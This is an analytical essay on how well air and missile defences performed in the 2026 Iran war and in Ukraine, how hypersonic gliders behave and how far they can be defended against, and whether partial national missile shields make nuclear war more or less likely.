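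The destruction of launchers was probably not the only cause, because drone launches also fell. Iran sent more than 2,000 drones in the first four days, or over 500 a day. From the fifth day it averaged 94 a day, according to RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*, a guest commentary based on its writers' own model of the fighting. A crew can launch a Shahed drone from a rail on a pickup truck and drive away, so hunting missile launchers would have done little to stop the drones. Strikes on Iran's leaders may have disrupted its command, and Iran may also have been saving weapons for a longer war.

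Iran still has many ballistic missiles. The New Arab's *US estimates Iran has up to 2,500 ballistic missiles* reports that in November American officials estimated the stock at 1,500 to 2,500, with low confidence. Israel estimated that Iran had 2,500 medium-range missiles before the war. American strikes often blocked the entrances to underground stores, and Iran has been digging its missiles out.

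### Blind spots and cluster warheads

The deadliest strike on American soldiers in the war was a drone attack that killed six of them at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March. A shortage of interceptors played no part. An Army investigation, described in Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), found that American and allied forces had intercepted most of that day's attack but had never detected this drone. The same day, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake.

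Iran made detection harder by attacking radars. It struck an early-warning radar in Qatar worth about $1.1 billion and a THAAD radar at the Muwaffaq Salti air base in Jordan, and satellite images suggest it hit others in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Cicurel thinks Iran could reach several of these sites because radars built to scan high altitudes often miss low-flying Shaheds. A drone that costs $50,000 to $70,000 can therefore threaten the sensor that a whole battery of interceptors depends on.

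A defender that loses a radar has less time to react and knows less precisely where the target is, so it fires more interceptors. The RUSI commentary mentions 10 or 11 interceptors used against a single missile, and eight Patriots against a single drone. Iran has kept attacking radars, although its claims are not always reliable. In November it said it had attacked an early-warning radar in Bahrain. The American military said it had intercepted two drones and there was no damage, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran claims strike on US base in Bahrain*.

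Iran increasingly used cluster warheads against Israel, which release between 24 and 80 small bombs high above the ground. The Israeli military assessed that more than half of the missiles fired at Israel in the first weeks carried them, compared with three known cases in June 2025. An interceptor has to reach the missile before it releases the bombs, because afterwards the defence faces dozens of targets spread over several miles.

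Cicurel reports that 3 percent of the ballistic missiles fired at Israel hit populated areas in the first two weeks, and about 27 percent on average between 13 and 22 March. Part of this rise was deliberate, since Israeli officials reportedly admitted letting some of the small bombs fall to save interceptors for larger warheads. Israel intercepted almost 90 percent of 650 missiles over roughly ten weeks, according to an Israeli newspaper cited by Breaking Defense. Results were much worse than that average in the middle of March, when Iran was firing far fewer missiles than on the first day.

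### Mixed salvoes and shrinking stocks

A ceasefire on 8 April halted most of the fighting, but it broke down over the summer. On 17 and 18 July, Iranian attacks on Muwaffaq Salti killed three American soldiers. In *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026), an unnamed American official said Iran had overwhelmed the defences by combining drones with advanced ballistic missiles, some of which could steer. Earlier in the war, the missile defence analyst Tom Karako had told Breaking Defense that such combined attacks were working in 2026, although Iran's previous attempts against Israel had mostly failed.

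Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, gives a more favourable account of its results. It said it had intercepted every missile in an attack on 28 July, but The Straits Times' *US military intercepts Iran missiles* (2026) notes that it did not say where they had been aimed. Central Command also refused to tell Turse how many attacks there had been. Turse's source also said that American forces were letting some missiles through to save interceptors, but only where they judged that no American lives were at risk.

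In September, Iran fired about 20 ballistic missiles at Jordan. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that American forces used 60 to 70 Patriot interceptors and more than a dozen THAADs to stop them, or about four interceptors per missile (Mint, *The US is burning through its supply of interceptors*). Some warheads still got through and struck aircraft on the ground because they separated into several projectiles as they approached (Yeni Safak, *US expends 70+ interceptors in single Iranian strike on Jordan*). If each interceptor had an independent 80 percent chance of stopping a missile, firing four at each would let through only about one missile in 600. So the chance per shot was much lower, the shots failed together, or the splitting warheads gave the defence many more than 20 targets.

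The number of interceptors the United States has left is secret, and estimates differ. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* estimated in late July that fewer than 1,000 Patriots and about 250 THAADs remained. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the United States had used about 1,700 Patriots and more than 200 THAADs by mid-July. Ignoring new deliveries, these figures imply that at least 63 percent of the Patriots and about 45 percent of the THAADs were gone. Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026) cites a CNN estimate that half the Patriots and nearly 80 percent of the THAADs had been used. If that were right and 250 THAADs remained, the United States would have begun the war with about 1,250, far more than the other figures suggest.

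The Pentagon's inspector general found in September that the war had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls". A Pentagon spokesman called reports of depletion "completely false", but the inspector general is more believable, having less reason to reassure allies or mislead Iran.

Gulf states were in a similar position by late March, though their shortages varied widely. Cicurel estimates, from his own assumptions about stocks and firing, that Bahrain may have used 87 percent of its Patriot interceptors, the UAE and Kuwait about 75 percent, and Qatar about 40 percent. Saudi Arabia may have used only a tenth of its various interceptors, so one country could run out while its neighbour still had plenty.

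Interceptor production does not yet match the number of missiles Iran can build. Western officials think Iran can make about 50 ballistic missiles a month. Firing two interceptors at each would take 100 a month, about twice the rate at which Lockheed Martin made Patriot interceptors in 2025. The company plans to increase production to about 2,000 a year, or 167 a month, but the expansion is planned to take seven years. Israel, Ukraine, the Gulf states and the American forces in Asia and Europe all want interceptors.

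### What Ukraine stops, and what it does not

Ukraine shows most clearly how much the results of air and missile defence depend on supply. Its General Staff reported that Russia launched more than 1,900 long-range drones between 22 and 28 November 2026 and that Ukraine stopped about 83 percent of them (UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*). Ukraine stopped about 8 percent of ballistic missiles that autumn.

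| Weapon | Launched | Stopped | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jet-powered Shaheds, 22–28 November** | 1,126 | 871 | 77% |
| **Slower Shaheds and decoys, 22–28 November** | about 780 | about 710 | 91% |
| **Ballistic and hypersonic missiles, September–November** | about 331 | 26 | 8% |

Ukraine supplied all the drone figures, and it counts jammed drones as stopped, along with those it shot down. The 91 percent includes decoys, which do little harm even when they get through. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, counts 255 jet drones and roughly 70 others that Ukraine failed to stop. Jet drones were about 60 percent of those launched that week and nearly 80 percent of those that got through. Russia's switch to jet drones therefore weakens the defence even when the total number of drones hardly changes.

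The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) takes the 26 interceptions from Ukraine's air force, which did not say how many missiles Russia had launched. The figure of 331 missiles launched is an estimate by the research group OSINT Frontline Data Lab. It includes 83 hypersonic missiles, but these do not explain the low interception rate. Even if all 26 interceptions were of the other 248 missiles, the rate for those missiles would be only about 10 percent.

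The main reason seems to be that Ukraine has very few Patriot interceptors. President Zelensky said Ukraine was receiving 12 a month, about a quarter of what it got under President Biden, and the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was holding up about 60 more. Russia was launching roughly 120 ballistic and hypersonic missiles a month. Firing two interceptors at each would take 240 a month, more than four times Lockheed Martin's average monthly production in 2025. If Ukraine received only about 36 interceptors in three months, 26 interceptions would be a high number for that supply, though Ukraine may also have used older stocks and other systems.

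The war with Iran contributed to this shortage. It drained American and Gulf stocks of Patriot interceptors just as Ukraine was urgently asking for more, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026). This has made it easier for Russian missiles to reach Ukrainian cities. In October the United States approved the sale of 500 Patriot interceptors to Ukraine for about $2.1 billion, or $4.2 million each, according to UNIAN's *Украинская ПВО сбила всего 8% российских баллистических ракет за три месяца*. Ukraine can use them only once they are delivered.

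Official totals can hide all this. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 attack drones and decoys, including 2,688 jet-powered ones, but only 11 Iskander-M or similar ballistic missiles. It doesn't give the number of launches, so readers can't tell from the total how well the defence performed.

### Cheaper ways to stop a drone

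Ukrainian interceptor drones cost about $2,500 each, but they are good value only if they hit often enough. Their hit rate is hard to measure because the General Staff's weekly interception rate combines them with aircraft, missiles, jamming and mobile gun teams. Foreign demand suggests that other armed forces think they work. By late March, the United States had sent 10,000 Merops interceptor drones to the Middle East, and Ukraine had sent 228 specialists to five countries there. But Ukrainian crews told the BBC that some Shaheds had become too fast for their interceptors, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026). A faster version of the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor, is in development.

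Guns are also cheap to fire. The RUSI commentary estimates, from modelling, that the United States and its partners fired about 509,500 rounds from rapid-fire guns in the first 16 days of the war against Iran, at a cost of around $25 million, and spent at least $19 billion on interceptor missiles. Guns protect only a small area, so most of the missiles had no cheap substitute, except the Patriots that Gulf states fired at drones. Becca Wasser, a Washington analyst, predicted that these states would soon have to save their best interceptors for ballistic missiles and let some drones through.

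There is much less evidence on lasers. Israel announced in 2025 that prototypes had shot down dozens of drones in combat, but the interception rate is unknown without the number of failed attempts.

### Did defence prevent attacks?

Defence can restrain violence in three ways. It may persuade an enemy not to attack, it may limit the harm if the enemy attacks anyway, and a country that has suffered little harm may feel less need to hit back.

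The evidence that defences deterred attacks is weak. Iran knew how well defended Israel was when it attacked in October 2024, because Israel and its partners had stopped nearly everything it fired six months earlier. Instead of giving up, it changed its weapons. In 2026 it adapted again, adding cluster warheads, firing mixed salvoes and aiming more often at oil facilities and ships. Russia was still sending about 270 drones a day in late November, although Ukraine was stopping five out of six.

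These cases are hard tests of deterrence, however, because Iran was retaliating each time and had strong reasons to do something visible, and Russia was already at war. Defence may also have prevented some attacks that governments considered and rejected, but those don't appear in the statistics and nobody can count them.

The price of each successful hit helps explain why Russia keeps launching Shahed drones. If a Shahed costs $70,000 and Ukraine stops 91 percent of them, Russia pays about $780,000 for each one that gets through. That is eleven times the price of a single drone, but only about half the price of an Iskander-K cruise missile. A state with a drone factory can keep attacking at those odds, although a small group with ten drones might give up.

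An attacker may also gain from missiles that are intercepted. Hamidreza Azizi of the International Crisis Group told the Wall Street Journal that Iran's objective had been to make the American presence in the region costly and unsustainable. If the United States fires four Patriot interceptors at an Iranian missile, it spends about $17 million and has four fewer for the next attack. If the attacker counts using up interceptors as success, a high interception rate lowers its chance of success much less than it seems to.

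In the best-documented case of restraint in this war, President Trump decided in late July against an intensive series of strikes on Iran that could have lasted two weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported that concern about munitions stockpiles contributed to the decision, along with diplomacy. A shortage of interceptors would have left American bases more exposed to Iran's retaliation, so it probably helped deter an American attack.

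The opposite happened before the war. The United States moved more THAAD and Patriot batteries to the region in the weeks before it attacked, and Cicurel credits them with absorbing Iran's first salvoes. An American president would probably have been less willing to start the war without them. Jervis's argument that defences can help their owner to attack was about nuclear weapons, but it seems to apply here too.

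### Did it limit the damage?

Defence clearly saved lives. About 650 ballistic missiles aimed at Israel killed 24 civilians. Interceptors provided only part of the protection, since Breaking Defense reports that 22 of the 24 were outside bomb shelters. Shelters also protected people from the small bombs that interceptors could not stop. They need no resupply during a war, and an attacker can't use them up by firing decoys.

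A few hits could still do great harm. One missile killed nine people in the Israeli town of Beit Shemesh on 1 March, and two more injured nearly 200 in Dimona and Arad three weeks later. The Pentagon estimated that a single strike on the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain cost about $200 million.

Defences protected trade and energy much less well than they protected people. In the first days, drones struck the Ras Tanura refinery in Saudi Arabia and the Ras Laffan gas plant in Qatar. Park found that nearly 70 percent of the weapons Saudi Arabia reported intercepting in the first three weeks were heading for its oil-rich Eastern Province or particular oil facilities. Refineries burn easily, so a drone with a small warhead can shut one down.

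Ships were harder still to defend. Of 26 projectiles known to have been fired at vessels in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz by late March, 14 hit. Patriot batteries on land could not cover every ship, and destroyers could protect only those nearby. Interceptors also cannot stop threats from keeping ships away. At the start of the war, Iran effectively closed the strait, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, by firing at ships or just threatening them (Finley, 2026, *The US says it thwarted an Iranian missile attack*).

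Shipping later recovered under American protection, but the recovery was fragile. *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP* relays an American claim that more than 4,000 commercial vessels had passed through the strait under protection in recent months. The British navy's monitoring centre recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in November, so the danger to any one ship was probably small. Even so, the consultancy Rystad Energy estimated that regional oil flows fell by about 20 percent in early November, partly because of the attacks and partly because of trouble at a Saudi pipeline. In early December oil still cost over 30 percent more than before the war, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

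An attacker needs a much lower success rate to disrupt trade than to destroy an air base. An army can keep fighting if one missile in ten gets through, but a shipowner with a single tanker and a civilian crew can avoid the area, and an insurer can refuse to cover the voyage.

### Did it give defenders room not to escalate?

The evidence for this is stronger, though not conclusive. After Israel and its partners stopped nearly everything Iran fired in April 2024, President Biden urged Israel not to escalate, and Israel replied with one small strike. After Iran's October attack, when many more missiles landed, Israel struck Iranian air defences and missile factories much more heavily. Israel's response grew with the damage, but it was also fighting a wider war by October, so the damage may not have been the reason for the heavier strike.

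A similar case arose on 7 June 2026, when Iran fired missiles at Israel for the first time since the April ceasefire. Israel said it intercepted them. Trump told a journalist he would ask the Israeli prime minister not to retaliate, since each side had now had its strike (Space War's *Iran launches missiles at Israel for first time since Mideast truce*). Asking for restraint would have been much harder if the missiles had killed a hundred people. An interim ceasefire deal followed later that month.

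Successful interception did not always have this effect. Saudi Arabia threatened in March to strike back if Iran's attacks continued, even though it was shooting down most of the weapons. In November, American jets struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island in response to attacks on American personnel and assets, according to Cyprus Mail's *Gulf tensions escalate after US strikes Iranian island* (2026). Bahrain had been intercepting Iranian attacks that week. A government may tolerate one failed attack but retaliate after the tenth, because every attack uses up interceptors and the next might get through.

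Defences that give both sides room not to escalate can also prolong a conflict. If interceptors stop most of what Iran fires, Iran can keep showing that it is fighting back without causing the deaths that would bring a much larger American response. The United States can answer with limited strikes and a naval blockade. Both can continue like this for a long time. In early December, nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking ships and Trump was saying he no longer needed a deal.

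## Do hypersonic weapons defeat missile defence?

Hypersonic weapons have a reputation for being unstoppable. Tracy's *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* quotes General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that there was no defence against them because they fly too fast. In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine stopped only about 8 percent of the ballistic and hypersonic missiles that Russia fired at it.

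Hypersonic weapons owe their reputation for defeating missile defence to more than speed, because ordinary ballistic missiles are just as fast. Hypersonic means faster than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5), or about 1.5 km per second. Any ballistic missile with a range of more than a few hundred kilometres exceeds that, and the longest-range ones reach about 7 km per second. But a long-range ballistic missile spends most of its flight above the atmosphere on a predictable arc, while a hypersonic weapon flies low enough to use the air for lift and to turn.

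Hypersonic weapons come in two main types. A boost-glide vehicle, such as Russia's Avangard or the one on China's DF-17 missile, rides a rocket to high speed and then glides to its target. A hypersonic cruise missile, such as Russia's Tsirkon (or Zircon), has an engine that keeps pushing it through the air.

Russia's Kinzhal, the most famous "hypersonic" weapon of the war in Ukraine, is hard to classify. It is an air-launched version of the Iskander-M ballistic missile, and it steers with fins on the way down. Wright and Tracy classify it as a ballistic missile in *Hypersonic Weapons*. In a later essay, Tracy lists it as a boost-glide missile but admits that the boundary is ambiguous.

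### How far away a radar can see one

The curve of the Earth hides low objects from a radar on the ground. A target at height h comes over the horizon at a distance of R × arccos(R / (R + h)), where R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km). That is about 710 km for a glider at 40 km, and about 3,360 km for a ballistic warhead at 1,000 km. Hills and buildings often block the view near the horizon, so the table also gives the distances for a radar that sees only objects at least three degrees above the horizon.

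| | Glider at 40 km | Warhead at 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| **Distance when it crosses the horizon** | 710 km | 3,360 km |
| **Warning at 5 km per second** | 2.4 minutes | 11 minutes |
| **Distance when it is three degrees up** | 450 km | 3,040 km |
| **Warning at 5 km per second** | 1.5 minutes | 10 minutes |

The lower figure for the glider agrees with Wright and Tracy, who expect radars to detect gliders at 400 to 500 km.

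Radar is only part of a warning system, however. Since the 1970s, the United States and Russia have had satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines. A long-range glider needs the same kind of large rocket as a ballistic missile, so these satellites detect both launches. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, calculated what satellites would detect after launch. Their model is based on the HTV-2, an American glider flight-tested in 2010 and 2011.

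Friction with the air heats such a glider to well over 1,000 °C, whereas a ballistic warhead coasting through space is usually at or below room temperature. In Tracy and Wright's model, the older American satellites could detect a glider that began at 6 km per second for the first 19 minutes of its glide, or about three-quarters of its maximum range. The newer ones could detect it for almost the whole glide. By the time it became too dim for them, it would have slowed to 1.6 km per second and could turn aside by at most 200 km, so it could only hit targets within an area about the size of Pennsylvania. The real sensitivity of the newer satellites is secret, so the model uses a published estimate for a similar system.

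The glider in the model begins its glide ten minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, and would need roughly another 16 minutes to cover the next 5,000 km. A country whose satellites detected the launch would therefore have around 26 minutes before the glider arrived, even if its radars saw the glider only for the last two or three.

### The price of gliding

Lift always comes with drag. The HTV-2 produced about 2.6 units of lift for each unit of drag, a number engineers call the lift-to-drag ratio (L). Wright and Tracy derive an equation for how fast a glider slows, which simplifies to

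**v² = c² − (c² − v₀²) × e^(2r / (L × R))**

Here v₀ is the speed at the start of the glide, v is the speed after a distance r, and c is the speed of a low orbit, about 7.9 km per second. R is again the Earth's radius, or more precisely the glider's distance from the Earth's centre.

A glider that starts at 6 km per second slows to 5.4 after 2,000 km, 4.5 after 4,000 km and 2.9 after 6,000 km. It loses speed more and more quickly because lift creates drag. Near orbital speed, a glider needs little lift to stay up, but it needs more as it slows.

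Drag also slows gliders enough that a ballistic warhead can reach a distant target sooner. Tracy and Wright compared a glider with a ballistic warhead of the same mass on the same rocket. The glider arrived slightly sooner than the warhead on its usual high arc, but later than the warhead on a flatter path called a depressed trajectory.

Turning reduces a glider's range even more. In one of Wright and Tracy's examples, a glider at Mach 10 turns 30 degrees to avoid something and then returns to its original heading. This shifts its path sideways by only about 100 km but cuts its remaining range from 985 km to 565 km.

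These results depend on the glider's lift-to-drag ratio. The designers of the HTV-2 had hoped for a ratio of 3.5 to 4. With a ratio of 4, the same equation gives a speed of 4.5 km per second after 6,000 km instead of 2.9. A better glider than the HTV-2 would therefore lose less speed than the model suggests, though drag would still slow it most near the target.

### Which defences a glider can avoid

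A hypersonic glider flies too low for the interceptors that protect the largest areas. In 2023, Wright and Tracy estimated the limits of the main American systems and assumed that other countries' systems were similar or soon would be.

| Interceptor | Where it works | Against a glider |
|---|---|---|
| **Homeland interceptors and the ship-based SM-3** | Above about 100 km | Only before the glide begins, when decoys can still fool them |
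| **THAAD** | About 40 to 150 km | Too high for gliders slower than about Mach 10 |
| **Patriot PAC-3 MSE** | Below about 40 km | Can hit gliders that have slowed to about Mach 6 in their final dive |

A Patriot battery has to be near the target it defends, and it protects an area a few tens of kilometres in radius. A circle with a radius of 30 km covers about 2,800 square kilometres. Ukraine covers about 600,000 square kilometres, so it would need more than 200 such circles even if they fitted together perfectly. A defender can use Patriot batteries to protect an air base or part of a city, but not a whole country.

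The late radar warning matters less for a battery beside the target. At 3 km per second, a glider needs two and a half minutes to cover the last 450 km, while a Patriot interceptor flying at 1.8 km per second can climb 30 km in under 20 seconds. Following the glider's turns is harder. Wright and Tracy explain that an interceptor should be able to turn two to three times as sharply as its target, and that the force available for turning grows with the square of speed. After accounting for the two vehicles' weights and shapes, they conclude that the interceptor has to be roughly as fast as the glider.

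To stay above Mach 6 in its dive, a glider should start diving at about Mach 10. If it must glide 1,000 km first, it has to start the glide at about Mach 13. That takes a much bigger rocket, because each extra kilometre per second multiplies the launch weight by at least 1.4 with the assumed solid fuel. An aircraft that can only carry weapons of up to 3,000 kg could launch such a glider from about 400 km away.

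A ballistic missile with a steerable warhead can often do the same job better than a glider. In the same calculation, an aircraft could launch one from about 1,000 km away, and the warhead would still be fast enough to escape the Patriot. Such warheads can turn near the target, though they can't turn much mid-flight. They also rely on older technology, and Wright and Tracy cite the US Congressional Budget Office's estimate that gliders could cost a third more. The main threat to a Patriot battery is therefore a warhead that is fast and manoeuvrable near its target, whether or not it glided there.

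### The combat record in Ukraine

Russia first fired the Kinzhal in March 2022, at two Ukrainian supply depots that it could have hit with older missiles. Ukraine had no Patriots at the time, and President Biden called the Kinzhal "almost impossible to stop". On 4 May 2023 a Patriot battery shot one down over Kyiv, and on 16 May Ukraine stopped six more. Tracy reports that about a quarter of Ukraine's attempts to intercept Kinzhals have succeeded since then.

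The early interceptions used an older Patriot interceptor from the late 1990s. Wright and Tracy put its speed at about Mach 4.7. By their rule, it should reliably hit a Kinzhal only if the Kinzhal has slowed to roughly that speed or is hardly manoeuvring. Either would suggest that the Kinzhal behaves much like the ballistic missile it was derived from.

The Tsirkon is a better test because it is clearly a hypersonic cruise missile. Russia claims it reaches Mach 9 and flies more than 1,000 km, but nobody has independently confirmed this. Most reports say Russia first used it against Kyiv in February 2024. Ukrainian media reported that air defences shot down both Tsirkons in an attack the next month, but this has not been widely confirmed either. By the end of 2024, Ukraine had reportedly stopped just over a third of all the Tsirkons fired. A Ukrainian air force spokesperson said that Tsirkons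 slow down as they dive through dense air, which makes them vulnerable to the Patriot and to SAMP/T, a French-Italian system. This is what the drag modelling predicts.

The two rates are not comparable, so they are not evidence that the Tsirkon is easier to stop. The Kinzhal rate is a share of Ukraine's attempts to intercept it, which leaves out missiles that nobody shot at, while the Tsirkon rate is a share of all launches.

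Ukraine's interception rate for the estimated 83 hypersonic missiles in autumn 2026 could be anywhere from zero to 31 percent, because The New Voice of Ukraine gives only a combined total of 26 interceptions for ballistic and hypersonic missiles.

The shortage of Patriot interceptors would have kept the interception rate low in any case. If Ukraine had fired its entire monthly supply of 12 interceptors at hypersonic missiles, one at each, and hit a quarter of the time, it would have stopped only three of about 28 a month, or 11 percent. Many of the other missiles it had to stop were not new. The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky says US delays on Patriot missiles are 'difficult to understand'* (2026) reports that Russia fired 165 missiles of various types in one week of November. President Zelensky said a significant portion were ballistic, particularly North Korean ones.

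Tracy argues that Western officials stopped treating hypersonic weapons as revolutionary after seeing them in use. This fairly describes what the officials said, but they also had reasons to play down a Russian success. Tracy is not entirely independent either, having helped write the modelling that predicted modest performance. The interceptions refute the claim that there is no defence, but they do not show that a Patriot could stop a fast glider, because neither Avangard nor the DF-17 is known to have been fired in combat.

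Iran also calls some of its missiles hypersonic. The best known, the Fattah-1, is a ballistic missile with a warhead that Iran says can manoeuvre, so it is closer to the Kinzhal than to a glider. The Israeli and Emirati totals for the 2026 war count such missiles together with Iran's other ballistic missiles, so they can't be used to work out a separate interception rate. Some of the missiles in the deadly July attacks on the Muwaffaq Salti air base in Jordan could reportedly steer, but Iran fired them together with drones, and nobody outside the American military can tell how much the steering helped the attacks succeed.

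### Interceptors for the glide phase

An interceptor that could hit a glider during its glide would protect a much larger area than one that can only hit it near the target. The United States is developing one called the Glide Phase Interceptor. It would have to reach the glider before the final dive slows the glider down, so Wright and Tracy think it would need to be considerably faster than today's interceptors. At that speed, it would face some of the same heating problems as the glider.

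Heath Collins, the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that the United States had already fielded interceptors for the last phase of flight, but he described interception during the glide only as feasible. The Atlantic Council's *The imperative for hypersonic strike weapons and counterhypersonic defenses* (2026) calls for both hypersonic weapons and layered defences against them. If a glide-phase interceptor works, attackers can respond with faster gliders on bigger rockets, or with more missiles than the defender has interceptors.

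### Who can build them

Russia, China and the United States lead the development of hypersonic weapons, and several other countries have smaller programmes. Russia announced in 2019 that its first Avangard regiment was on duty, and China declared the DF-17's glider operational the same year. The United States has had more trouble. It moved to shorter-range weapons after difficulties with the HTV-2, and in 2023 its air force decided not to buy an air-launched glider that had failed several tests.

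A small group that can add a $249 computer to a drone is still far from being able to build a hypersonic glider, which must stay stable and intact through minutes of intense heat. The heating rate grows roughly with the cube of speed, so a vehicle at Mach 6 heats up about eight times as fast as one at Mach 3. *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* (2022) describes the technology as expensive to obtain and of little benefit to countries that are already dominant.

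Steerable ballistic warheads are easier to build and will probably spread more widely. The "hypersonic weapon" that North Korea has reportedly tested appears to be one. Countries can also get help from a supplier, as the Houthis did with drones. Zelensky says Russia constantly helps North Korea improve its missiles by using them against Ukraine.

Almost all owners of such weapons will therefore be governments, which have cities and armies to lose. The threat of retaliation still deters them, and the important question is how hypersonic weapons affect that threat.

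### Do they make nuclear war more or less likely?

President Putin presented Russia's new weapons in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences. Scientific American's *The Physics and Hype of Hypersonic Weapons* explains that in 2002 the United States had left the treaty limiting such defences and then begun to build a network that Russia saw as a threat to its deterrent. One of the new weapons, Avangard, can glide beneath the interceptors that protect the American mainland. If it guarantees that Russia could retaliate, it supports mutually assured destruction.

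Avangard, Russia's hypersonic glider, suits retaliation better than a surprise attack. Satellites can detect it from launch, and it takes longer to arrive than a ballistic missile on a flat path, but a retaliating country doesn't need surprise. The benefit to Russia is small for now, since Russia has hundreds of missiles and the American homeland system was built to stop only a handful. Avangard mainly protects Russia's ability to retaliate in case American defences become much better.

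*Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* makes the opposing argument, warning that the spread of hypersonic weapons may make general war more likely by speeding up decisions about nuclear defence. Tracy and Wright's results weaken this argument for the United States and Russia, whose satellites would still give them most of the flight time as warning. The argument is stronger for a country that relies on radar alone, because its warning of a long-range attack could fall from about ten minutes to two. Its government might order forces to launch as soon as an alarm sounds, or let officers in the field decide whether to launch. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists both among the dangerous ways states may respond when they think their nuclear forces are vulnerable.

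Giboi (2026), in *Canada's Hyper-fixation on Hypersonic Technology*, argues that hypersonic weapons are hard to track, identify or intercept because they cannot be classified as either ballistic missiles or air missiles. Satellites make tracking easier than Giboi suggests, but they can't reveal a weapon's target. Once a ballistic missile's engine stops, the defender can calculate roughly where an ordinary warhead will land. A hypersonic glider can still turn, so for much of its flight the defender may not know whether it is heading for an air base or for nuclear missiles nearby.

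Satellites also cannot detect whether the warhead is nuclear. The United States became interested in long-range gliders after the September 2001 attacks partly to avoid this confusion. It wanted to hit terrorists quickly with conventional explosives, but all its long-range ballistic missiles carried nuclear warheads, and another country might have mistaken a launch for the start of a nuclear war. A different kind of weapon reduces that risk only as long as other countries believe it is never nuclear, but Russia's Avangard glider is nuclear, and many shorter-range missiles can carry either kind of warhead.

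A conventional attack can also look like preparation for a nuclear one. America's newer gliders are meant partly to destroy air and missile defences in a regional war. Some of the sensors that support those defences also warn of nuclear attack. If a glider hit one of these sensors, the country that owned it could not be sure that the attacker only wanted to clear a path for its bombers.

States can make such mistakes about familiar types of weapon too. In November 2024 Russia hit a factory in Dnipro with the Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile with less than intercontinental range. Ukrainian officials first said it was an intercontinental missile, a type that countries deploy only with nuclear warheads. The missile had already landed by then, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to fire back. A nuclear-armed government that made the same mistake while the missile was in the air would have only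 minutes to correct it.

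## Does a national missile shield make nuclear war less likely?

Russia presents its Avangard glider as insurance against better American missile defences. Governments and strategists have argued about such defences since the 1960s. A shield that stopped every missile would remove much of the danger of nuclear war, but nobody has built one. They disagree about partial shields, which would fail against a full attack but could still make a first strike more tempting.

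### How a partial shield can reward a first strike

Suppose A and B are nuclear rivals. B has 400 warheads, and A builds a shield that can stop 50. If B strikes first with its whole arsenal, 350 warheads get through, more than enough to destroy A. If A strikes first and destroys 90 percent of B's warheads on the ground, B has only 40 left, and the shield may stop them all.

| Warheads that reach A | Without the shield | With the shield |
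|---|---|---|
| **B strikes first** | 400 | 350 |
| **A strikes first and B retaliates** | 40 | possibly none |

The shield hardly helps A if A waits to be attacked, but if A strikes first, it might let A survive retaliation that would otherwise be catastrophic. B's leaders can also work out that 350 of their warheads would arrive if they fired now, but perhaps none would if they waited for A to strike. A would still destroy B in return, so B has no reason to attack in calm times. But if B's leaders come to think that A is about to strike anyway, they have a strong reason to fire first, or to launch at the first alarm without checking it.

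B also has a reason to build more weapons. To get 40 warheads past the shield after losing 90 percent of its force, it would need 900, which is 500 more than it has, to offset a shield that stops 50. If B launched all 900 before losing any, 850 would arrive, more than twice as many as before A had a shield. Hiding its existing weapons better would be less dangerous for everyone. If submarines and mobile launchers let 90 of the original 400 survive, 40 would still get through.

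A sensible government might never risk its cities on an untested shield. Even with a 90 percent chance of stopping each of the 40 warheads, the shield would stop all of them only about 1.5 percent of the time, and on average four would get through. A's leaders should therefore still feel deterred, especially since they have to allow for the shield working worse than it appears to. But B's planners can't rely on that, because they have to allow for it working better. Because both governments plan cautiously, B builds more weapons and A gains little safety.

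### Protecting missiles instead of cities

A defence of missile silos has the opposite effect. Suppose A has 100 silos, B aims one warhead at each, and a warhead that arrives has a 90 percent chance of destroying its silo. Without a defence, ten silos survive. If interceptors around the silos stop half of the warheads, 50 get through and destroy 45 silos, so 55 survive. A then has more than five times as many missiles to retaliate with, though the same interception rate would be disastrous for cities. B can still deter A, because A's cities are as exposed as before.

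Defending command posts and warning radars works in much the same way, since a state can't retaliate if nobody is left to give the order. A rival can also check what such a defence is for, because short-range interceptors around a remote missile field can't protect a city 1,000 km away.

The first US-Soviet agreement on missile defence, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, followed this reasoning. It banned nationwide shields and allowed each country two small sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field. A 1974 protocol cut this to one. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, which Russia still maintains, while the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and soon closed the site. Both sides kept adding strategic warheads for more than a decade after the treaty, so the absence of nationwide shields was not enough to end the arms race.

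In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) followed. The Congressional Budget Office's *Strategic Defenses* (1989) estimated the cost of protecting missile silos as a separate mission from Reagan's wider plan. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over SDI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. The two countries still agreed to scrap a whole category of missiles the next year, so SDI research did not make arms control impossible. Cost, technical problems and weak political support eventually ended SDI.

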